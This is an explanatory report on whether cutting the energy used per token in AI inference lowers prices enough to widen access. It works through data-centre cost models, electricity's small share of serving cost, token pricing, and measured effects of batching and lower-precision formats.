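# Does more energy-efficient AI inference make AI services cheap enough to widen access?

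## The claim, and how an AI service is produced and priced

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an output, such as a chatbot's reply, a translated page or computer code. Developers train a model for a few months and then run it for as long as people use it. Most inference runs in large data centres on specialised processors, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw a lot of electricity.

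Many researchers and company leaders think that using less electricity for inference would open AI to more people. In its strongest form, the argument is that if engineers can get the same answer from less electricity, the answer costs less to produce, sellers can charge less for it, and people who could not afford AI begin to use it. Efficiency would then help both the climate and poorer users, which is probably a large part of the argument's appeal.

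### Where the claim comes from

The link between efficiency and inclusion goes back at least to *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a position paper from the Allen Institute for AI. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the group worried that universities could no longer keep up. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, they found that 75% to 90%, depending on the conference, aimed at higher accuracy, while far fewer aimed at efficiency. They wanted reviewers to reward efficiency as well, so that AI would become "both greener and more inclusive".

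*Green AI* aims to include more people in AI research, so that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write a good paper, and it mentions students and academics in emerging economies in particular. In its formula, the cost of a research result grows with E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing one example, D the size of the training data and H the number of experiments. Only E matters to someone who uses a finished service, so the paper supports the claim about cheap AI services by extension at most.

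The version about customers comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, he predicted that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". A month earlier he had told a US Senate committee much the same, adding that the supply of energy would limit the supply of AI. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni (2025) quotes that testimony critically in *AI Doesn’t Need More Energy — It Needs Less Concentration of Power*. By March 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, Altman was describing a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", like water, and in the same appearance hoped to make it "too cheap to meter".

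The forecast in the blog post applies only "as datacenter production gets automated". Altman imagines robots that mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories, and so build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Hardware would then become so cheap that electricity made up nearly the whole cost of AI, and saving electricity would save money almost one for one. Until then somebody still has to pay for the hardware, and the forecast gives no particular reason to think that a saving in electricity is worth much to a customer today. The forecast also doesn't depend on more efficient models, because cheaper power would lower the cost too. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman called for a quick move to nuclear, wind and solar energy, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*.

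The claim has become almost a stock sentence in technical papers. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Allan, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop of 44 specialists, says that work on more efficient systems "lowers costs, increases access". *ChunkFlow* (2026) presents a way of generating images and video with less GPU memory, which its developers expect to "democratize access" to such generation. *SEED* (2026), which describes a method for speeding up text generation, says that efficient inference may make advanced models "more accessible to researchers, developers, and users with limited computational resources". The last two claims appear in short statements of broader impacts, where researchers can speculate a little, and neither statement gives a price or a number of users.

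Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that academics and smaller companies lose out because they cannot afford GPUs. They propose a market in permits that would reward companies for using fewer computations. They grant that lower energy bills already give companies a reason to be efficient, but call this incentive "indirect and insufficient".

Most research on efficiency has not examined the effects on users. In *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 studies of energy-saving techniques but left broader social and economic effects out of scope. During screening, they found several papers that claimed efficiency without measuring energy, and added a rule to exclude them.

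### One request, from the phone and back

When someone types a forty-word English question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone sends the text over a mobile or wifi connection to a data centre, which does most of the computing. Software there splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes and that sellers use for billing. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so this question comes to a little over fifty tokens. The same question would take more tokens in some other languages. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the token count for the same text differed by up to fifteen times between languages.

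A server then runs the model in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole question at once and stores intermediate results in a working memory called the key-value cache. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and for each token it reads the cache and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The main work in prefill is arithmetic, while in decode it is moving data in and out of memory.

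The server rarely does this for one person. It decodes many requests side by side, and Aun and colleagues write the work behind each decoded token as

work per token = W ÷ n + K

W is the volume of the weights, which the chip reads once per step however many requests share that step, n is the number of requests, and K is the volume of the request's own cache. If the phone user is alone on the server, the chip reads all of W for each token, but if 32 people share it, each token's share is W/32. Sharing therefore cuts the hardware time (chip-hours) needed to produce a given number of tokens, and it generally cuts electricity use too.

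Energy per token is the electricity used to process or produce one token. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats it as a result of the combination of model, hardware, serving software and kind of work, and warns against giving a model a single figure.

Engineers usually give energy per token in joules. One joule is one watt for one second, and 3.6 million joules make a kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a mid-range figure of 1.8 joules per output token, within a range from a fifth of that to four times as much. A 300-word answer, some 400 tokens, would then use 720 joules, or 0.2 watt-hours, and one kilowatt-hour would cover 5,000 such answers. Altman gives 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query, without explaining the calculation. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that this figure is older than the GPT-5 models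 and that the true amount depends on what the user asks for.

Data centres use power for cooling and power conversion as well as computing. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power use divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1 would mean there was no such overhead. PUE does not capture waste inside the computing equipment, such as the power drawn by idle processors. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* cites Google's production measurements, in which total serving energy was about 1.7 times the energy of the active AI chips, counting host computers, idle capacity and the building's overhead.

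The serving cost is the total cost of the hardware, buildings, electricity, staff and upkeep needed to answer users' requests, with capital costs spread over the years of use. The electricity share is the percentage of this cost that pays for electricity. Researchers seem to disagree about how large it is. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for measuring the power that language models use, cites a Microsoft sustainability report and calls electricity the "single largest component of ongoing operating cost". *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), itself a Microsoft paper, attributes "a large percentage of the total cost" to the amortisation of AI hardware, which spreads its purchase price over its working life.

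Electricity is a larger share of operating cost than of total cost, because operating cost normally leaves out the purchase of the chips. When the chips are included, electricity is a small part of the total in large data centres. A token's share of the chip's purchase price depends on how long it occupies the chip, so halving the electricity used per token doesn't change that share if the token still takes as many chip-seconds.

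Once the answer is sent back to the phone, someone has to pay for it. If another company built the app, that company pays the API price, a charge per million tokens for calling the model over the internet, usually with a higher rate for output than for input. If the phone's owner deals directly with the company that runs the model, they may have a subscription, a flat monthly fee under which each extra question costs nothing until they reach a limit. Or they may use the free tier, which usually has tighter limits or weaker models. There are also hybrids, such as the monthly token allowances that, according to Aun and colleagues, China's three mobile operators sell much like data bundles.

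Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) compares the token to the unit on the electricity meter. The comparison works for billing but not for cost, because a kilowatt-hour is a fixed quantity of energy, while the work needed to produce a token varies. Serving n identical requests together, each with an answer T tokens long, takes T × (W + nK) of work, where W is the work per step that the requests share and K is the work per step for each request. Serving them one after another takes nT × (W + K), which is more, though the token counts are the same. Aun and colleagues prove from this that no meter can at once add up across requests, ignore how busy the server is and match cost exactly.

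A posted token price reflects at best an average cost, and the seller bears the risk of a half-empty server. List prices also vary more than tenfold between providers. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating inference as the conversion of energy into tokens, uses that spread only as motivation, not as evidence of what a token costs to make.

### Four steps and a rule

Between a joule saved in the data centre and a new user with a phone, four things have to happen.

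1. Energy per token to serving cost: the saved electricity has to lower the total cost of serving.
2. Serving cost to price: the seller has to hand some of that saving to buyers.
3. Price to use: buyers have to use more because the price is lower.
4. Use to wider access: some of the extra use has to come from people who had little or no access before, since existing customers may simply ask for more.

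For a saving that leaves hardware time unchanged, a multiplication links the first three:

Percentage fall in price = energy cut × electricity share × (cost ÷ price) × pass-through

Percentage rise in use = percentage fall in price × price elasticity

The energy cut is the percentage fall in electricity use per token. Multiplying it by electricity's share of serving cost gives the percentage fall in that cost, since only the electricity part shrinks. Multiplying the result by cost ÷ price gives the saving as a percentage of what the customer pays. Cost ÷ price can be well below one for a seller with a wide margin, or above one for a seller who is losing money to win customers. Pass-through is the part of a fall in cost that reaches buyers as a lower price. Price elasticity is the percentage rise in use that follows a one per cent fall in price, and it can only be estimated from evidence on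 demand.

The rule in the first line follows from the cost and price of a token. If a token costs C to serve, including S for electricity, and sells for P, then cutting energy use by a fraction e saves the seller e × S per token. If the seller passes on a fraction r of that saving, the price falls by r × e × S. Dividing by P gives the fractional price cut, r × e × (S ÷ P), which equals r × e × (S ÷ C) × (C ÷ P).

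Because the factors multiply, one very small factor makes the result very small, however large the energy cut. The electricity share limits the claim most, but Altman predicts that this share will climb towards 100%. If it did, it would no longer limit the claim.

The rule leaves out some savings, though. Many techniques that save energy, such as sharing a server, also save hardware time, so the seller spends less on chips as well. The rule then needs a second term, the cut in hardware time multiplied by hardware's share of the cost, which is added to the first before the other factors apply. In a data centre where the electricity supply limits output, using less energy per token also lets the operator produce more tokens and spread the cost of chips and buildings over all of them.

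The rule does not apply to the free tier, because a price of zero cannot fall. Savings there can benefit users only through looser limits or a better model. A falling price also does not by itself show that anyone saved energy, because *Photons = Tokens* separates the developments that have made AI cheaper into those that reduce energy per token and those that reduce only the cost per token in dollars.

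### What "access" can mean

The fourth step depends on what access is, and people who make the claim have different things in mind.

If access means any use at all, a person needs a phone and a connection before the price of AI matters. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) cites World Bank figures for 2023 in which one gigabyte of mobile data cost about 5% of monthly income per head across the continent, against a United Nations affordability target of 2%. That money goes to phone companies and, in taxes, to governments, so cheaper inference does not lower the price of data.

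Access can also mean use of the best models. Somebody on a free tier has access in the minimal sense but may well not have it in this one. The four steps apply most directly here, because sellers charge for their strongest models and a lower price could let more people use them. This sense is also close to what Altman means when he says he wants superintelligence to be "cheap, widely available".

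Access can also mean being able to run and adapt a model oneself, which requires an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. The undergraduate in *Green AI* wants something like this. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) presents a training method that shortens chains of reasoning, in the hope of making small open models practical for people who would otherwise depend on large commercial services. There is a partial precedent in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), which reports that computing per watt doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2009, letting work move from mainframes to personal computers. People who run a model on their own machine pay no API price, so pass-through doesn't apply and they keep the whole saving on electricity, but they must first pay for a machine that can run the model.

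## Cost models: how much of the cost of serving AI is electricity

Outsiders can estimate electricity's share of the cost of serving AI better than they can estimate margins or pass-through. Companies keep most of their actual costs private, but anyone can find rough prices for chips, buildings and power. Researchers combine these prices into a cost model, usually a spreadsheet for a hypothetical data centre that resembles real ones.

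### How a cost model works

An operator buys chips, network equipment and buildings up front, and pays for electricity, staff, upkeep and taxes as it goes along. To add a one-off purchase to a yearly bill, the modeller first annualises it, which means turning it into an equal charge for every year of use. The charge is the purchase price multiplied by a capital recovery factor (CRF):

CRF = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

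In this formula, n is the number of years the equipment lasts and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect on their money. Banks use the same formula to set the fixed repayment on a mortgage. Over five years at 6.4%, the factor is 0.24, so $100 worth of chips costs $24 a year. Of that, $20 is the purchase price spread over five years, and $4 pays for the use of the money. The factor depends heavily on the lifespan. At the same discount rate, it is 0.38 over three years and 0.18 over seven.

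The site's yearly cost is the annualised price of its servers, networks and buildings, plus its running costs. Buildings last much longer than chips, so a smaller share of their price counts towards each year's cost.

### Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a model of this kind in 2026. It describes an imaginary site owned by a US hyperscaler, one of the handful of companies that run data centres on the largest scale. The site has one gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment, draws all its power from the grid, and contains only Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. Epoch uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. Land doesn't wear out, so Epoch counts only the return that the money tied up in it could have earned elsewhere. The total cost is about $8.5 million per megawatt a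 year, or $8.5 billion a year for the site.

Three inputs determine the electricity bill. The price is 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of US states' industrial prices in 2024, which Epoch weighted by the number of data centre projects in each state. The PUE is 1.14. The utilisation rate, meaning the average power draw as a fraction of capacity, is 71%. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

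1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kWh

7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion, or 7%, of this site's $8.5 billion yearly cost. If engineers halved the electricity used per token without freeing any chip time, the yearly cost would fall by about $0.3 billion, or 3.5%. If the operator priced the service at cost, a customer's $10 bill would fall to $9.65.

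The 7% figure depends a good deal on the inputs. Epoch gives two alternative totals, about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The table combines these totals with higher electricity prices and holds everything else constant.

| Computing equipment lasts | Yearly cost at 8.34 cents per kWh | Electricity share at 8.34 cents | At twice that price | At three times that price |
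|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | 4.5% | 9% | 13% |
| Epoch's main case | $8.5 billion | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 7 years | $7 billion | 8.4% | 16% | 22% |

Electricity makes up a larger share of the cost when chips last longer, because the yearly charge for the hardware shrinks while the yearly power bill stays the same. Neither a very short nor a very long chip life is very likely. According to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an article from a newsletter on a venture investor's site, the big cloud companies write off AI servers over four to six years.

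Data Gravity takes 5 cents as what a hyperscaler might pay under a good long-term contract in a region with cheap power, and 15 cents as the price where power is scarce. The US industrial average, 9.17 cents in June 2026, falls within this range. The middle price column, at nearly 17 cents, is above it, and the last column, at 25 cents, is far above it. At 5 cents, electricity's share in Epoch's main case would be a little over 4%.

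Utilisation matters less. If the site drew its full power all year, the share would rise from 7% to 9.5%.

### Checks against other estimates

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses a simpler method and gets a slightly lower share. For a 400-megawatt American site over three years, it counts $4 billion for construction, $5.6 billion for hardware, just under $600 million for electricity, $184 million for staff and about $40,000 for water. Electricity is 5–6% of the total, and the article calls costs of this size "essentially rounding errors". But the method charges the whole building to the first three years, which overstates the building's share. With Epoch's factor of 0.13 instead, the building would cost about $1.6 billion over those years, and electricity would be about 7% of the total.

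SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimates hourly costs per chip. Its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* covers the GB300, the successor to the chip in Epoch's model, and gives a power draw of 2.12 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the host processors, network cards and cooling. Owning the chip costs a large hyperscaler about $2.31 an hour, and renting one at retail costs $5.00.

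At Epoch's electricity price, 2.12 kilowatts cost 17.7 cents an hour. That is 7.7% of the $2.31 hourly cost, probably an overestimate because few chips draw their full allowance day and night. At 71% of that allowance, the share is 5.4%. The same 17.7 cents is 3.5% of the $5.00 retail rate, which is the 7.7% share multiplied by the cost ÷ price factor of 0.46 ($2.31 ÷ $5.00).

The agreement with Epoch is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch also takes its server prices from SemiAnalysis. In a separate estimate, *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026), written by employees of the computer maker Lenovo, puts the five-year cost of a server with eight B300 chips, close relatives of the GB300, at $1.013 million including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $2.90 per chip-hour, of which 17.7 cents would be 6%.

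Data Gravity looked at recent purchase orders for GB300 racks. Buyers paid just under $5 million per rack, or about $5.7 million with installation. Five years of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $1.1 million, which is 16% of the combined total. Electricity's share falls to 11% at 10 cents and 6% at 5 cents. These shares are on the high side because the total leaves out the building, the staff and the cost of capital.

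Electricity makes up a larger share of the cost on older chips. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), also published by SemiAnalysis, reports energy and cost for training runs on the H100, a chip from the generation before the GB200. Training uses the same chips and power supply as inference, though the workloads differ. A model the size of GPT-3 took 2.46 joules per token and cost 54.2 cents per million tokens, while Llama 3 405B, a larger model from Meta, took 8.8 joules per token and cost $1.95 per million. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up about 10.5% of the cost in both cases. An H100 cost its owner only $1.42 an hour, so hardware costs were smaller relative to the power bill.

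The cost of owning a chip for an hour has risen since then. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts it at $1.84 for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin, Nvidia's newest design. Electricity's share of the cost will keep falling if chip prices grow faster than power draw, whereas Altman's forecast depends on that share rising.

### From joules to cents

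Joules per token can be converted into dollars per million tokens, the unit in which users pay. One joule per token is a million joules, or 0.278 kilowatt-hours, per million tokens. That much electricity costs 2.3 cents at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 2.8 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

*Photons = Tokens* gives a mid-range figure of 1.8 joules per token, at which a million output tokens need about 4.2 cents' worth of electricity. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks AI prices on his blog, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens in November 2026 for two flagship models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs $10. DeepSeek listed its open-weight model V4-Flash at $0.28 in August 2026. Doubleword, a company that hosts other developers'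 models, charges $0.18 for a later release of V4-Flash, or $0.09 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours.

The next table compares the cost of electricity with some of these prices, at 1.8 joules per token and at a fifth of that, the low end of the range in *Photons = Tokens*.

| Model and seller | Price per million output tokens | Electricity as share of price, at 0.36 J per token | At 1.8 J per token |
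|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | $40 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | $10 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | $0.50 | 1.7% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, Doubleword | $0.18 | 4.6% | 23% |

A flagship model probably uses more than the mid-range figure of 1.8 joules per token, though its developer doesn't publish the number. But electricity would make up a tenth of a $40 price only if the model used about 170 joules per token, nearly a hundred times the mid-range figure. Free electricity would therefore not noticeably change what developers pay for GPT-6.2 Astra.

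The 23% in the last row can't be right once the cost of the chip is included. A GB300 running at its full 2.12 kilowatts uses 7.6 million joules an hour and costs its owner $2.31 an hour. Each joule per token therefore adds about 30 cents to the total cost of a million tokens, of which 2.3 cents is electricity, as before. At 1.8 joules per token, a million output tokens would cost 55 cents to make, three times what Doubleword charges. To break even on output at 18 cents, a host with these chips must use less than 0.6 joules per token. This seems feasible, because V4-Flash uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for any one token. At 0.6 joules, the electricity costs 1.4 cents, or 7.7% of the price.

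Saving electricity can lower prices more at a host with thin margins, where the saving is 7.7% of the price, than for a flagship model, where it is a tiny fraction of 1%. But as long as the host pays the full cost of its chips, electricity's share of the price can't rise much above its share of the cost.

Saving one joule per token without reducing the time the chip is busy cuts costs by 2.3 cents per million tokens. If the same change also frees the chip for the corresponding time, the saving is about 30 cents, thirteen times as much.

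Many energy measurements cover only the chip. The GB300's power limit is 1.4 kilowatts, two-thirds of the all-in 2.12 kilowatts, and Ostrovsky's overview for Epoch, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), puts the chips' share at less than half of a data centre's power. If a technique halves the chip's power draw and the rest stays the same, the electricity bill falls by at most a third, and perhaps by less than a quarter.

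### The case for a larger share

Some people use much higher figures than 7%. The economist John Quiggin, who posts on the blog Crooked Timber as John Q, estimates OpenAI's electricity use in *AI Electricity use* (John Q, 2026). He takes the company's cost of revenue for 2025, roughly $8 billion, supposes that 25% of it went on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and gets 20 billion kilowatt-hours. He presents the 25% as a supposition and gives no source for it, though he says he had reached the same total before from reported costs per token.

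One commenter thought even 25% was too low, because he expected the cost of answering queries to be mostly electricity. Quiggin replied that the other big cost is Nvidia's chips, "which don't last that long", followed by the data centre itself. He is right, but those costs also suggest that 25% is too high. For electricity to reach a quarter of the cost in Epoch's main case, power would have to cost about 37 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than four times the price in the model. For an owner of GB300s, it would have to cost about 34 cents. OpenAI also rents much of its computing power, and the rental price includes the owner's profit margin, which lowers electricity's share further. With 7% in place of 25%, Quiggin's method gives 5.6 billion kilowatt-hours, which strengthens his main point that current use needs only a modest amount of electricity.

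On-site power generation is a better reason to expect electricity to make up a larger share of the cost of serving AI. Grid connections can take years, so developers are building their own gas plants. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect more than half of the data centre capacity that the US adds each year to run on such plants by 2028. Their electricity costs more than grid power. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a site in Memphis where Elon Musk's company xAI rented portable gas generators, which have far higher unit costs than big power stations. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* describes a company that usually sells cruise-ship engines and now has a deal to power a data centre. Developers accept the higher costs because a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $10–12 billion a year,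 so starting early is worth more to them than cheap power.

None of the three gives a price per kilowatt-hour that could be used in Epoch's model, which assumes all power comes from the grid. Electricity's share of the cost would be 13% if on-site power cost twice as much as grid power, and 18% if it cost three times as much.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, models how various changes would affect the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt US site, which it estimates at around $10 billion. Doubling the electricity price lowers that value by $441 million, or 4.4%. For sites that start out on their own gas power, doubling the cost of the turbines lowers it by $168 million, while doubling the price of the gas lowers it by only $20 million. These generators run only until the grid connection arrives, so a permanent plant would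 have a bigger fuel bill. Still, much of the extra cost of on-site power seems to lie in the equipment, and an operator who has already paid for the turbines saves only the fuel when a model becomes more efficient.

Electricity's share of the cost is most clearly large on old chips that have lost nearly all their value. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of serving a model with 70 billion parameters on second-hand V100 chips costing about $60 each. Over three years at US electricity prices, serving a million tokens cost 26 cents, of which 20 cents was electricity. On new B200s it cost 18 cents, of which electricity was about one cent. Saving energy on the V100s would cut costs substantially, but only because they use so much energy.

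### Buildings and cooling

Much of a data centre's construction budget goes on transformers, backup generators, cooling plant and substations, and their size depends on how much power the computers draw. If a model needs less power, an operator could in principle build less of all this. These capital costs aren't part of the electricity share, but a fair account of what energy efficiency might be worth should include them.

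Builders quote construction costs per megawatt, which allows a rough calculation. *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), from the consulting firm CRA, gives about $12 million per megawatt for a hyperscale site, and ChinaTalk gives $8–12 million for the US. At those rates, Epoch's gigawatt would cost $8–12 billion to build. Multiplying by the factor of 0.13 gives $1.0–1.6 billion a year, which is already included in Epoch's $8.5 billion. Adding the electricity bill brings power-related costs to $1.6–2.2 billion a year, or 19–25% of the total.

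The building and electricity together cost about three times as much as the electricity alone, and their share reaches the 25% that Quiggin supposed for electricity. The building adds 15 to 22 cents to each of the site's 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours, on top of 8 cents for the electricity itself. At one joule per token, a million tokens then cost 6 to 8 cents instead of 2 to 3. Data Gravity finds a similar share for an operator who rents rack space at market rates, with the facility bill making up 18% to 26% of the total cost over five years.

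The 19% to 25% is an upper estimate in that it counts the whole building, including walls and offices that would be there anyway, but it leaves out the power and cooling equipment inside the racks. Data Gravity finds that everything in a rack that doesn't come from Nvidia, including the power shelves, cold plates and steel frame, makes up less than 8% of its price. Counting all of that would add at most six percentage points.

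An operator can save very little of this directly in a finished data centre, because the yearly charge for the building stays the same however much power it uses. Someone who plans a new site could build it smaller. If the power needed for a given output halved and the builders halved everything that scales with power, the total cost would fall by 10% to 13%, compared with 3.5% from the electricity bill alone. But builders size transformers and cooling for the highest power the site may draw, so a technique that lowers only the average power reduces the electricity bill but not the construction cost.

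### What an imaginary site leaves out

The accuracy of these models depends on their public inputs. Epoch adapted an earlier model by Amelia Michael, and changing the size of the site, the type of server and several prices lowered the total from $10.8 million to $8.5 million per megawatt a year. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, which used the earlier model to compare a site in the US with one in the United Arab Emirates, says that its estimates "are best treated as provisional" because public data are sparse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a similar caution about their own estimates and trust the trends more than any single figure. A reader of the ChinaTalk article objected that its numbers imply $26 billion for a gigawatt, while Nvidia's chief executive usually quotes $40–60 billion.

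Errors of this size don't change electricity's share much. If Epoch's site cost $10.8 billion a year, the same power bill would be 5.5% of the total instead of 7%, so undercounting the hardware overstates electricity's share.

Electricity estimates vary even more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on an investment site, cites Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon's estimate of $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt. This is more than double Epoch's figure because it is based on a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site running at full capacity. Using Rasgon's estimate in Epoch's model would raise electricity's share of the cost to 14%. Rasgon still calls operating costs modest relative to the capital outlay.

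A harder problem is that cost models estimate the cost of running a site, but people buy tokens. The cost per token is the cost per second divided by the number of tokens produced in that second, which depends on demand. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports 42 tests of open models on H100 chips at different rates of incoming requests. On the same hardware, the cost per million tokens varied by up to 36 times, depending only on how many requests arrived. At one request per second, the open model Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million tokens, more than the researchers would have paid for a much stronger commercial model. An almost idle chip costs its owner as much per hour as a busy one and usually draws less power, so electricity is probably well below 7% of the cost of those tokens. The share calculated for a modeled site is therefore a poor guide for a small company or public agency that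 runs its own chatbot for a few hundred people. Such operators would save far more by keeping their chips busy than by cutting power use.

The cost models also cover only the data centre. The $8.5 billion excludes the cost of the researchers who developed the AI model, the computing time used to train it, and marketing and customer support. A developer that sells access to its own model has to recover all of these costs from the same token price, so electricity for inference is a smaller share of its total costs than of the data centre's.

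## Measurements: what cuts energy per token, and whether it also cuts hardware time

Epoch's cost model puts electricity at about 7% of the cost of serving AI, so a technique that saves energy cuts costs far more if it also lets the chip finish sooner. A simple relation connects energy and speed:

energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second

A chip that draws 700 watts and produces 1,000 tokens per second uses 0.7 joules per token. If better software raises output to 2,000 tokens per second at the same 700 watts, energy and hardware time per token both halve. If the chip instead draws 350 watts and still produces 1,000 tokens per second, energy per token also halves, but the operator needs as many chips as before.

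### What the meters cover

Two large studies from 2026 measured energy on real hardware. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, ran 46 open models on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, across seven kinds of task, from chat to video generation. They tested 1,858 combinations of model, chip and settings. For text, they measured the server while it was handling as many requests as the settings allowed, and divided the electricity it used by the tokens it produced.

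*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Zeyu Yang and Wes Armour of Oxford University, compares 86 models released between July 2024 and August 2026. Yang and Armour used six machines, from a consumer graphics card to a server with eight H100s, and drew the workload from seven benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and tool use. They kept requests queued at all times and discarded measurements from the start and end of each run, when the server was only partly full.

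Both groups read the GPUs' own sensors, so their figures cover little more than the chips, which Chung and colleagues say use 50–70% of a data centre's power. SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Energy per token* does not treat such readings as interchangeable with figures that divide a site's whole power budget by its output.

An energy saving can disappear when the measurement includes more of the hardware. Yang and Armour compared the GB10, the chip in a small Nvidia desktop machine, with the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. The GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the card for the same work, according to the GPU sensors. But the card's reading includes its memory and the GB10's doesn't. When they counted the whole GB10 package, the ratio rose to 1.03.

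Neither study could measure closed models, and Yang and Armour stopped at models with 400 billion parameters because they couldn't afford to test larger ones. They also warn that their figures apply to busy servers, not lightly loaded ones.

### Techniques that get more tokens out of a chip

Batching, or serving many requests together, brings some of the largest energy savings. A full batch spreads the work of reading the model's weights, and the power the chip would draw anyway, over more tokens. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token three- to fivefold.

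Yang and Armour also recorded speed. They ran seven model configurations on the server with eight H100s, both with one request at a time and at full load. With one request, the server produced one-eleventh as many tokens per second but still drew two-thirds as much power, and each token took 6.6 times as much energy. If electricity is 7% of the cost at full load, serving one request at a time costs nearly 11 times as much per token. Only about 4% of the extra cost is electricity, and nearly all the rest is for chips and buildings used well below capacity.

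Larger batches make each user wait longer for each token, because every step contains more work. This is presumably one reason Doubleword charges half as much to customers who can wait a day. The chip's memory also limits batch size, because it has to hold the caches of all the requests. In Chung's tests, a single H100 could run OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for at most 64 requests at once. Two H100s had room for 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68% below the single chip's.

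Long prompts also reduce the gain. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran random text of fixed length through H100 and H200 chips. With ten-token answers, going from one request at a time to 16 cut energy per token 6.3-fold for prompts of about 500 tokens, but only 1.17-fold for prompts of about 4,000.

Lower numerical precision means storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits. Many open models come in a 16-bit format called BF16, and some developers also publish an 8-bit version, FP8. FP8 halves the weight data the chip must move from memory and leaves more memory free for caches, so larger batches fit. Recent chips can also do more 8-bit than 16-bit operations per second. Across 28 matched pairs, Yang and Armour found that FP8 used 27% less energy on average and that benchmark scores hardly changed.

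Chung and colleagues found that the benefit of FP8 over BF16 depends on the batch size. In small batches, the chip is underused, and the extra work of converting numbers between formats outweighs the savings. The table gives their median results for FP8 compared with BF16. The last column is a rough calculation that sets electricity at 7% of the cost and assumes all other costs scale with the time between tokens.

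| Requests served together | Energy per token | Time between tokens | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | +30% | +7% | +9% |
| 17–64 | +1% | −12% | −11% |
| 65–256 | −11% | −11% | −11% |

In the middle row, the cost falls by 11% although the chips use as much energy as before.

Sparse attention saves work on long texts. Attention is how a model takes earlier tokens into account when it produces a new one. In standard attention, the chip reads the whole key-value cache at every step, so each token takes more work than the one before. Yang and Armour observed this in outputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Energy per token rose two- to fivefold between the first 8,000 tokens and the last 8,000. Throughput fell to 19–46% of its starting level while the GPUs' power dropped much less, so the late tokens took more hardware time as well as more electricity.

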